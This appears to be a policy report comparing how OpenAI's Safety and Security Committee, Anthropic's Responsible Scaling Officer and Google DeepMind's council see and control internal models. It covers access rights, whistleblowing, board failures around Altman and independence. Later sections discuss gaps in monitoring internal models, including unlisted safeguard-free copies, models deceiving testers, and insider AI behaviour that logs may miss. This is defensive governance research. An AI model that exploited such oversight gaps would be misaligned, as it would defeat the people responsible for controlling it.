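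A year later, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gave the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, rights of his own. He can attend all board and committee meetings of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC). He must also receive all information regularly shared with the PBC's directors, plus anything else they get about AI safety and security. Delaware obtained similar terms. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* reports that Kolter will receive "all director information regarding safety and security".

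These rights are useful because Kolter might notice that a contract or budget raises a safety problem when the board committee discussing it does not. But they mostly entitle him to what the directors already get, so they don't help him if management tells the directors nothing about a model.

The SSC can also demand more information from the company's leaders, and Kolter says it has often asked for it. A manager who wanted to hide a model from the SSC would therefore have to hope that nobody asked about it, or be willing to lie.

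The closest thing to direct access is in the California memorandum, which gives the nonprofit as a whole a right to the PBC staff and models it reasonably needs. This could cover unreleased models, so an SSC with technical staff could perhaps run its own tests. However, the memorandum doesn't mention logs of how OpenAI's own staff use a model. It also relies on the PBC to provide access, so the nonprofit would still have to know which model to request.

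Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has fewer explicit rights to information but works inside the company. Anthropic's list of the officer's duties doesn't mention a right to demand documents, inspect logs or enter a restricted project. The duty to oversee the policy's implementation implies that the officer can ask questions, and few employees would refuse to answer a co-founder like Jared Kaplan. But that depends partly on Kaplan's standing in the company, and a more junior successor might be denied access to some projects.

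Much less is public about Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). Teams evidently send it some information, since Google's 2025 model cards seem to describe it reviewing test results. Google hasn't said publicly whether the council can demand more, or what access it has to models and logs. Judging by the public evidence, a team could keep a project from the council by not bringing it forward. Internal rules may well prevent this, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

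### Anthropic's procedure for reporting breaches

Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They must be able to choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, document the report and its findings, and protect whoever made the report from retaliation.

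Anthropic published a more detailed version of this procedure in December 2025. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, describes it in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anonymous reports went through a reporting tool called NAVEX and reached the RSO by default, while reports about the RSO went to Anthropic's president. The current rule requires that a board member receive reports about the RSO. This sounds more independent, but a director who was also an executive would satisfy it.

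The board gets an update every quarter on reports of possible breaches, including those that Anthropic couldn't substantiate. This is a good rule, because directors who heard only about confirmed breaches couldn't tell if the company was dismissing complaints too readily. The policy doesn't specify how much detail the updates must contain, and a bare count of reports and outcomes wouldn't help the directors much. Anthropic must notify the board promptly only if it decides that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, so a disputed complaint could wait up to three months.

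The procedure also covers only breaches of the RSP, so an employee who thought a secret internal model was dangerous would have to argue that Anthropic had broken one of the RSP's rules. That could be difficult, because the rules on internal models often depend on what Anthropic itself has determined. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic describes two other channels for staff: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The forum might suit this employee better, but Anthropic describes only the channel for RSP breaches as anonymous.

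Sharing Risk Reports widely lets staff check them against what they know. Anthropic notes that the 200 or more employees who receive the unredacted version can object if the public version leaves out something important. A manager who wanted to keep a dangerous model out of the report would need every recipient to be unaware of the model or stay silent about it. The company has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

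This check used to be broader. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance. It narrowed the rule because some information might be both "material to our risk assessment" and sensitive enough to need tighter access limits, especially as the company grew. That is understandable, but most staff may now be missing facts relevant to how risky the models are. The policy also doesn't specify who the 200 are. If few of them worked on unreleased models, few would notice that one was missing from the report.

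OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a series of scandals that year. According to AIWI, Google DeepMind had published no policy, or only fragments of one, by December 2025. AIWI compared whether the policies were public, not how well they worked, so its comparison doesn't show that a report at OpenAI would reach the SSC or that Google's channel is worse. But experts can't point out flaws in a policy they haven't seen. AIWI adds that many employees don't know their company has a reporting system until it is too late.

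Publishing a whistleblowing policy doesn't make it safe to use. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for whistleblowers on financial misconduct. In 75% of successful cases in 2021, the whistleblower had first reported the problem internally. The victims had also done so in 95% of the retaliation cases that the commission documented. The second figure partly reflects how common internal reporting is, and neither comes from AI companies, but an employee could still reasonably worry about using an internal channel. Anthropic had informally given METR some information about how much staff used its system, but no AI company had yet published regular figures on reports and their outcomes.

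### ChatGPT and the features of GPT-4

In 2022 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the organisation and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she thought the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on the organisation's leaders keeping the board informed.

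OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time, testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. This didn't surprise her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial. She came to believe that Altman had little interest in helping the board oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, also a director, testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication".

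Zilis isn't a neutral witness, because she works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and has four children with him, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes. But her testimony matches Toner's, and Toner had already given the same account on a podcast in 2024.

Toner complained that directors routinely heard too little about major developments, as reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). OpenAI could argue that the ChatGPT launch didn't look like a matter for the board. ChatGPT used a model from the existing GPT-3.5 series, the company presented it as a research preview, and boards don't usually approve every new product. That would be a fair defence of not telling the board about this launch, but it wouldn't answer Toner's broader complaint.

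According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays the journalist Ronan Farrow's account that Toner discovered this by asking for documentation, and that the committee had not approved the most controversial features.

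Toner's request shows how asking for documents can correct a briefing. However, she knew there was paperwork to ask for only because Altman had mentioned the features.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the model's public launch in March 2023, without completing the safety review that its agreement with OpenAI required. A New Yorker investigation by Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16* (2026), gives the fullest account of how the board found out. As McCauley was leaving a board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored".

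OpenAI's responsibility is less clear than this account suggests. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, Microsoft was responsible for the breach itself. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leadership didn't know about the deployment at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the company having advised against it. If Altman still didn't know when he briefed the board, he had nothing to disclose. But at least one employee knew by the end of the meeting and thought it serious enough to tell a director.

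Finding out was even harder for outsiders. In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". It later denied that the Indian tests had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that they had. A director who relied on public statements would have been misled until that confirmation.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By 2023, senior staff were also having trouble getting reliable information. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, later testified in a sworn video deposition that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had exempted a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation, which may well concern the same episode, about GPT-4 Turbo, released in November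 2023. A part-time director would have been even less likely than Murati to know whether such an exemption existed.

David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, told the jury that if Musk's lawyers proved this allegation, a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he had not investigated the facts himself. But his reasoning is sound, because nobody who skipped the review could have been sure beforehand that the model was safe.

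The directors eventually stopped believing Altman. McCauley testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, assembled about 70 pages of Slack messages as evidence against Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. The board obtained these internal records because one of its members worked at the company and was willing to collect them.

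The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Toner testified that there was no single cause, only "a pattern of behavior" (Fortune, 2026). In a 2024 podcast interview, she said the directors had taken so long to act because Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation each time they raised a concern (Fortune, 2024). This is a common difficulty with incomplete briefings, since any one omission is easy to excuse and directors may have to collect several before they see a pattern.

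Altman denies the central charge. Asked at the trial whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so", Hairsine reports. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* adds that OpenAI portrayed the lawsuit as an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's AI company. Murati had complained about Altman but wanted him back, and she testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

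The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to PBS, so it never had to decide whether Altman had misled the board. Toner and McCauley also have an interest in defending a decision that led to them losing their seats. Even so, the general pattern is credible, even if some of the details are wrong, because four former insiders with quite different loyalties gave compatible accounts under oath of a chief executive who left people uninformed or misinformed.

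OpenAI then commissioned a review of the events, which involved a dispute over incomplete briefings, but never published a report. New directors apparently had to rely on an oral briefing to learn the findings. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received one, but someone with direct knowledge told the New Yorker that this was "an absolute, outright lie".

### Which later rules would have helped

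The old board's failures came despite its formal power. It could dismiss the chief executive, which the public documents don't let any of the three offices do, and it eventually did. But it couldn't consider delaying ChatGPT's launch, because at least some of its members didn't know the launch was planned.

The rules OpenAI adopted later might not have alerted overseers to this launch either. The SSC's briefings cover major model releases, and in November 2022 a research preview based on an existing family of models might not have counted as one. Kolter's right to the board's information wouldn't have helped, because the board wasn't told. A rule requiring notice of every new public product would have been more reliable, though the committee would also have received many trivial notices.

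The unapproved GPT-4 features would be easier to catch now. An SSC member in Toner's position could cite a written power when asking for the paperwork, though someone would still have to be sceptical enough to ask.

If OpenAI tried to release a model without a safety review today, and the release counted as major, the SSC should notice that it hadn't been briefed on the evaluations. California's SB 53 would also make it legally risky for the company to ignore its published framework or mislead the public about it. However, the Preparedness Framework already allows the chief executive to skip the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so a chief executive who wanted to do so would have less need to pretend that the lawyers had waived it.

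The India test would probably be the hardest to catch. The SSC's authority covers OpenAI and the companies OpenAI controls, which don't include Microsoft, and a limited trial by a partner might not count as a major release. Anthropic's RSO reviews deployment partnerships and could insist on contracts that require partners to report their tests, which would partly address the problem. But a partner willing to skip a safety review might not report that it had done so. At OpenAI, the employee who spoke to McCauley would now have a published whistleblowing policy, but the board might still depend on that employee to learn of the test.

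## Independence from leadership

An overseer who learns about a dangerous model must also be willing to object to it. That is harder if the people who want to use the model can dismiss the overseer, or if a delay would cost the overseer money. A company's documents can give some idea of what an overseer risks by objecting, but they can't prove that the overseer is independent, because some people would speak up despite the risks and others would stay quiet even in a secure job.

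### Six parts of independence

An overseer's independence depends first on who appoints them and who can remove them, and then on whether they report to the company's executives or to the people who supervise those executives. An overseer with a second job may end up judging their own work, and one who owns shares may lose money if a launch is delayed. Overseers without their own staff and budget have to rely on the teams they are checking for both. The law may also require an overseer to put particular interests first, which gives them a good reason to refuse when pressed to agree.

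| | Anthropic's RSO | OpenAI's SSC | Google DeepMind's RSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Not public | Presumably the nonprofit's board | Not public |
| Reports to | Decides with the chief executive, then informs the board and the LTBT | The nonprofit's board | Not public |
| Other jobs | Last known holder is chief science officer | Members are part-time, and most also seem to sit on the company's board | Last known co-chairs are executives |
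| Financial stake | Last known holder owns over 1% of the company | The nonprofit has a large stake; members' own holdings are unclear | Not public |
| Staff and budget | Not public | Can ask for staff through the nonprofit; none known | Not public |
| Legal duty | No special duty known | Only the mission counts on safety | No special duty known |

### A co-founder as overseer

Jared Kaplan, the last known Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), is also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he helps lead the research that the RSO is supposed to keep safe. An online biography, *Jared Kaplan*, also lists him as an associate professor at Johns Hopkins University.

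According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, a company owned by the seven co-founders would receive a single "Class F" share. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders and decides the election of any directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) doesn't choose. Anthropic planned to issue it just before going public, which it did in November.

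Kaplan doesn't control the share himself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists him and Sam McCandlish, his predecessor as RSO, among the seven members of the founders' company. If each member's vote counts equally, Kaplan needs three others to vote with him to form a majority. When a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

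Kaplan also has a large financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total. Each founder owns about 1.4% of the company, and the seven together own about 10%. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that such stakes would give the founders only limited influence without special voting rights.

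The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove it, since the remaining 20% is still a fortune and they may want the shares they donate to be worth as much as possible. They would also keep their votes, since according to Lichtenberg they could give away 98% of their shares without losing their say over the Class F share.

This arrangement probably makes Kaplan more independent of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. A hired compliance officer who angered Amodei could lose their salary and much of their influence. Amodei might be able to remove Kaplan as RSO, but Kaplan would presumably keep his shares and his standing as a founder. A successor who wasn't a founder wouldn't have the same protection.

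Kaplan is much less independent of Anthropic's commercial success. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. As RSO, Kaplan would have to judge whether automated research has become too dangerous while helping to lead that research and owning part of a business that depends on it.

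Kaplan also has a say in who supervises him. As RSO, he sends decisions on Risk Reports to the board, and he is one of the seven people who control the election of some of its members. The board's chair, Daniela Amodei, is another founder, Anthropic's president, and the chief executive's sister.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The trust is Anthropic's main check on its founders. Anthropic describes it as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. It can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic to balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects, but doesn't require them to put safety first.

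In late October, one of the trust's five seats was empty. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, national security specialist Richard Fontaine, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them is best known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

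The trustees can't themselves dismiss an RSO or overrule a deployment decision. Popular AI notes that the filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They could replace directors until the board was willing to act, but this would be slow, and the model might already be in use by then.

The trust can temporarily lose even its majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a board with seven seats in early October. The trust was entitled to fill four of them, but one had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break most ties. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the vacant seat. These rules predate Anthropic going public, and the company may since have changed how it breaks ties.

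Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can also override the trust if employees join them. Employees would presumably take part through a special class of shares that Anthropic is giving them, which carries votes only on certain matters. If Mowshowitz is right, Kaplan could help overrule the body that is supposed to be Anthropic's most independent check on management. But the trust's power does not expire, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company once enough founders have left.

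According to loops, the trust's trustees elect their own successors for one-year terms, but neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public in early October. This makes it hard to know what else could limit the trust. An unpublished clause could make the trustees easier or harder to remove than they appear.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the trust some more immediate powers in April 2026. The trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This power matters most for independence because it should stop management from choosing a sympathetic reviewer. But Anthropic still makes the initial choice, so the trust can reject a poor candidate more easily than it can propose a better one.

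Loops adds that Anthropic must notify the trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party. This gives the trust a chance to act through its directors, although the requirement doesn't cover using a model inside Anthropic.

### OpenAI's two boards

None of the known members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) works for the company. They are directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, which appoints and can remove the directors of its business, a public benefit corporation (PBC). On paper, the SSC is the most independent of the three offices.

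The main weakness is that the boards of the nonprofit and the PBC share most of their members. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, was the only director of the nonprofit who wasn't also a director of the PBC. So when the nonprofit's board supervised the PBC's board, its members were largely supervising themselves.

The Delaware Department of Justice had already obtained a commitment that the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would not sit on the board of its public benefit corporation (PBC). At least one other director of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation also had to be off the PBC's board within a year of the October 2025 reorganisation. Paul Christiano's appointment apparently meets this requirement, because the Foundation announced that he would join its board and the SSC but would only be a non-voting observer on the PBC's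 board.

If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) otherwise has the members the company named in 2024, two of its five members are now outside the board of the public benefit corporation (PBC). The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, help govern the business that the committee oversees. Sam Altman also sits on the board that the SSC reports to.

The overlap between OpenAI's PBC board and the SSC is less worrying because members of both are legally required to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. In practice, directors may find it hard to separate the mission from financial interests. A launch date, for example, affects both safety and revenue, and a director who has just studied the sales forecast may be influenced by it when judging whether the launch is safe.

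Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, even though it is partly about standing up to the PBC. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own legal counsel.

Christiano's appointment also created a conflict of interest in his work as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. If he tested models there, he would be examining a company he helps to govern when the models were OpenAI's, and he might learn a competitor's secrets when they were not. He will therefore recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations.

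Christiano's recusal protects the government's work and its relations with other companies. It doesn't apply to his work on the SSC, which might have to consider whether OpenAI should give that government body access to a model. The government also loses one of its most experienced people for evaluations. That loss may be justified, because he can presumably spot a weak technical argument more easily than most directors.

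Other directors have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. Neither is known to be on the SSC. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe app offers models from OpenAI and its rivals. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI models.

Whether such ties make a director less independent depends on the definition. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that Altman is the only director who is an employee or manager, so the board is independent under a narrow definition, but it argues that most directors have interests that could affect their judgment. A customer might want a new model quickly, but would also suffer if the model were dangerous. No public evidence shows that these interests have changed a decision, and D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

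### DeepMind's failed attempts at separation

As far as outsiders can tell, the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) is the least independent of the three offices. The executives last known to chair it might well object to a launch, but their careers depend on the leaders they would be opposing.

Alphabet's board is the nearest body outside management. Most of its directors don't work for the company, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control a majority of shareholders' votes. The directors also oversee a large business in which frontier models are only one concern. No public rule requires the RSC to report to them, and they have no equivalent of the mission-only duty at OpenAI.

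When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board. In 2019 the Economist's magazine *1843* reported that an agreement between the companies would give this board ultimate control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Google never published the names of the board's members, and the board reportedly met only once.

DeepMind set up one independent body that worked in public, a panel of outside experts that reviewed its health care projects from 2016 and published annual reports, some of them critical. The panel was free to criticise but had no power to ensure that it continued, and the arrangement ended after Google decided in 2018 to absorb the health team.

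DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had considered a form used by nonprofits because they didn't think a single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks that year. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups, which brought the lab closer to Google's products.

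Google had an understandable reason to refuse, because it was paying for expensive research and would have given up control of the results. But the history suggests that an ethics body is fragile if the company it oversees can close it. OpenAI couldn't close the SSC as quietly, because the nonprofit would first have to notify California's attorney general.

### Separating oversight from assurance

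The EU Code of Practice, one standard for comparing these offices, divides responsibility for the most serious risks among four roles. Executives such as a head of research are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive supports and monitors the company's efforts to manage those risks. A board committee or other independent body oversees the whole process, and an assurance provider, such as an internal auditor, tells that body whether the process is adequate.

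The code allows companies to adapt this division to their own structure, but the safest way to comply is to choose a supporting executive who isn't also responsible for research or product development. Kaplan doesn't fit that description. His duty as RSO to oversee the safety policy resembles the supporting job, but as chief science officer he would normally be one of the people who own the risks. This alone doesn't put Anthropic in breach, because it may have given the supporting job to somebody else or met the commitment in another way.

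OpenAI's SSC fits the oversight role well. The RSC might also fit, since the code mentions councils as a possible form of oversight, but a council led by executives would have difficulty qualifying as independent. None of the three offices provides assurance, and each would benefit from having someone else check the information it receives.

Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, has argued that frontier developers need an internal audit function. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, so the managers they examine shouldn't be able to direct them. In the common "three lines" model, the people doing the work are the first line and manage its risks day to day. Risk specialists are the second line and advise and challenge the first. Internal auditors are the third line and check whether the other two are doing their jobs.

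Schuett thinks auditors could find weak safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and offer whistleblowers someone to approach outside their management. At Anthropic, for example, auditors could examine whether the evidence behind an RSO's approval supported it. The company's annual check of its procedures doesn't do this.

He also acknowledges some drawbacks. Audits slow people down, and managers can win auditors over or steer them towards harmless subjects. Auditors who don't understand how a model could deceive its testers may approve a useless test because the paperwork is in order. These are good reasons to hire technically skilled auditors and let the board decide their pay, but they don't undermine the case for having internal auditors. Banks have them even though they also have risk officers and outside regulators.

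### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of the companies' governance. It scores the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for a framework that doesn't mention the practice, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. One researcher made the initial governance assessments, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

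Risk governance was one of four equally weighted subjects. The table gives the three companies' overall governance scores and their results on some of the criteria most relevant to independence.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance overall | 49% | 35% | 11% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 10% |
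| People who can challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% |

Anthropic had the highest governance score of the 12 developers, and the median was 20%. A company that copied the best commitment on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, so developers could raise their scores by adopting practices that others had already put in writing.

Anthropic scored well for the RSO and the LTBT, while OpenAI scored well for the SSC. OpenAI's 50% for challenging management came from its Safety Advisory Group, but according to the study, leaders can make decisions without the group. Anthropic got 75% for the RSO, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the officer made risk decisions or challenged the people who made them, which is the same problem that arises under the EU code.

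These scores measure written commitments rather than conduct, because the researchers considered only the frameworks. A company with good internal auditors and a vague framework would score badly. Google DeepMind's 11% shows that it discloses little about its governance, but doesn't prove that its reviewers are weak. Alphabet has internal auditors, although it isn't clear whether they examine frontier models.

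The scores are also out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the February 2026 rewrite and the trust's new powers over external review, and they didn't assess the latest edition of Google DeepMind's framework. The study didn't cover OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general because they aren't part of a framework, so the scores don't reflect the commitments that do most to protect the SSC.

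### Insiders, outsiders and the freedom to object

Insiders probably see more than outsiders, who are freer to object. OpenAI's history mostly supports the first point. Ilya Sutskever could gather internal messages, while outside directors did not even know ChatGPT was launching. But insiders can also have trouble getting reliable information, as Mira Murati did when she was chief technology officer.

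The second half of the theory is less certain. Of the three offices, only the SSC, whose members aren't employees, is known to have formally requested delays. This fits the theory, but Kolter disclosed the requests only because he had to testify in court, and nobody has questioned the RSO or the RSC in the same way. Staff objections can also succeed, as they did when OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra.

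Objecting can be risky for either group. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, then within days signed a letter with most of OpenAI's employees calling for his return. Many of those employees stood to lose valuable shares if the company collapsed. The outside directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had less to lose, since a board seat wasn't their livelihood. They didn't change their minds, but they lost their seats and could no longer object from the board.

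None of the offices clearly combines inside knowledge with independence. Kaplan probably sees a great deal and can oppose Amodei at little risk to himself, but he would be objecting to a business he helped to found and has a financial interest in. The LTBT's trustees don't share that interest, but they learn about models mostly from Anthropic's reports and briefings. The RSC's members presumably have some inside knowledge, but they have no visible protection if they use it to oppose a launch.

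The SSC could come closest. Kolter and Christiano understand the technology, don't work for the PBC and have no vote on its board. But they seem to have no one inside OpenAI who works for them. The nonprofit could use its right to request staff to give the committee a few full-time researchers, who would work alongside the people building the models but report to Kolter. The nonprofit would have to make sure that the PBC couldn't decide their pay or promotion.

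## What full visibility would require, and how close anyone has come

Even researchers who reported only to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) would need to know which models existed before they could examine them. Nobody is publicly known to have full visibility of the models at any of the three companies, though Anthropic has set a goal that could provide part of that visibility by January 2027.

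### Five conditions

An overseer with full visibility would have a list of models that met five conditions:

- The list includes every model inside the company.
- It is current.
- It shows who uses each model and for what.
- The overseer can consult it, and the records behind it, without asking the people they oversee.
- The overseer can find out if somebody has left a model off.

A complete list of models can be of little use a month later. A quarterly list could have left out Claude Mythos Preview for the whole six weeks between its first use by Anthropic's staff and the company's public assessment of it. Full visibility also requires knowing what each model is used for, because the same model may be harmless when it summarises meetings and dangerous when it helps to train its successor. Overseers can look without asking only if they have direct access, since briefings, demands for documents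 and reports from staff all depend on somebody else's cooperation.

Detecting omissions is the hardest part, because reading a list doesn't show what is missing from it. A pharmacy's register of controlled drugs is useful largely because an inspector can compare it with the stock on the shelves and with suppliers' delivery records. At an AI company, the best independent record is probably the record of computing use, since training or running a large model takes many specialised chips. If a data centre's records show a big job that doesn't match any listed model, somebody has to explain it. This check works best if different people keep the computing records and the list.

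### A copy without safeguards

A good test of this definition is a small, unofficial variant of a well-known released model, such as a copy that three researchers have retrained so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Developers have good reasons to make such "helpful-only" models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that testing one gives a better idea of the most dangerous things a model can do. It also notes that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack, and so could a malicious employee.

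A list of products or model families would miss this copy, because it would fall under the original's entry. Retraining usually takes far less computing power than training from scratch, so the job might not stand out in the data centre's records either. To catch it, the company would need to list every distinct set of weights that anybody runs and record which model each came from. A large developer might have thousands of entries, most of them for routine experiments. Software could create the entries automatically, but the overseer would still need help sorting through them.

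An overseer wouldn't necessarily learn of the copy under Anthropic's current rules. The copy's main danger is that a person could misuse it, and the risk of misuse alone doesn't bring an internal model into a Risk Report, even if the copy is more dangerous than the version customers use.

Anthropic addresses the problem in its policy's recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that once models can automate research, developers should account for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than their products, and for people modifying a model without authorisation. The controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. But Anthropic doesn't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

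Anthropic's retired goal on alignment had a similar gap. The company planned to check samples of training data for its "mainline models" first, and later for other models in high-stakes use, such as internal ones used for evaluations. When it announced in October that it no longer ran the checks routinely, it didn't mention having extended them to those other models.

### How the three offices compare

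Anthropic doesn't state in its Responsible Scaling Policy or its safety roadmap that it keeps a complete list of its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't mention such a list in their public descriptions of their overseers, but it is less certain whether they do so elsewhere. All three presumably have some internal system for tracking models, because engineers need to find them and allocate chips. Outsiders can't tell whether any of these systems is complete or whether the overseer has access to it.

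In the table, "documented" means a company or government has put something relevant in writing, and "unknown" means the public record doesn't settle the matter.

| | Anthropic's RSO | OpenAI's SSC | Google DeepMind's RSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | Unknown; documented for some internal models, through Risk Reports | Unknown; documented for regular reports of unclear scope | Unknown |
| Current | Unknown; Risk Reports documented every three to six months | Unknown | Unknown |
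| Users and purposes | Unknown; central records of "critical" work are a documented goal | Unknown | Unknown |
| No need to ask | Unknown | Documented only for access that the company provides on request | Unknown |
| Omissions detectable | Unknown; documented signing of internal outputs and reports from staff | Unknown; documented whistleblowing policy | Unknown |

No company is known to have said that its overseer fails one of these conditions, so most of the gaps mean only that the company hasn't disclosed whether the condition is met. Google DeepMind's column in particular shows how little the company discloses, and the RSC may see more than outsiders can confirm.

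An RSO who also helps run research, as Jared Kaplan did when last known to hold the post, may hear about most of the important models anyway, but could still miss something like the copy made by three researchers. The SSC has the strongest written rights and could ask OpenAI for a list of every set of weights in use, but it isn't known to have done so.

### Anthropic's plan for "eyes on everything"

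Anthropic's roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for "moving toward" an "eyes on everything" state in its internal AI development. The company wants comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical development activities. AI would search these records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and AI models. According to the Responsible Scaling Policy, AI would also look for training processes and data that are inconsistent with Claude's constitution.

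In some ways, a log of activities would be better than a list of models. If it included every training job, it would show the three researchers' copy being made, and probably who made it. But the company's summary of the goal doesn't define "critical". Removing a model's safeguards ought to qualify, since one of Anthropic's aims is to make sure nobody has manipulated its training. A small experiment could still fall below whatever threshold the company sets.

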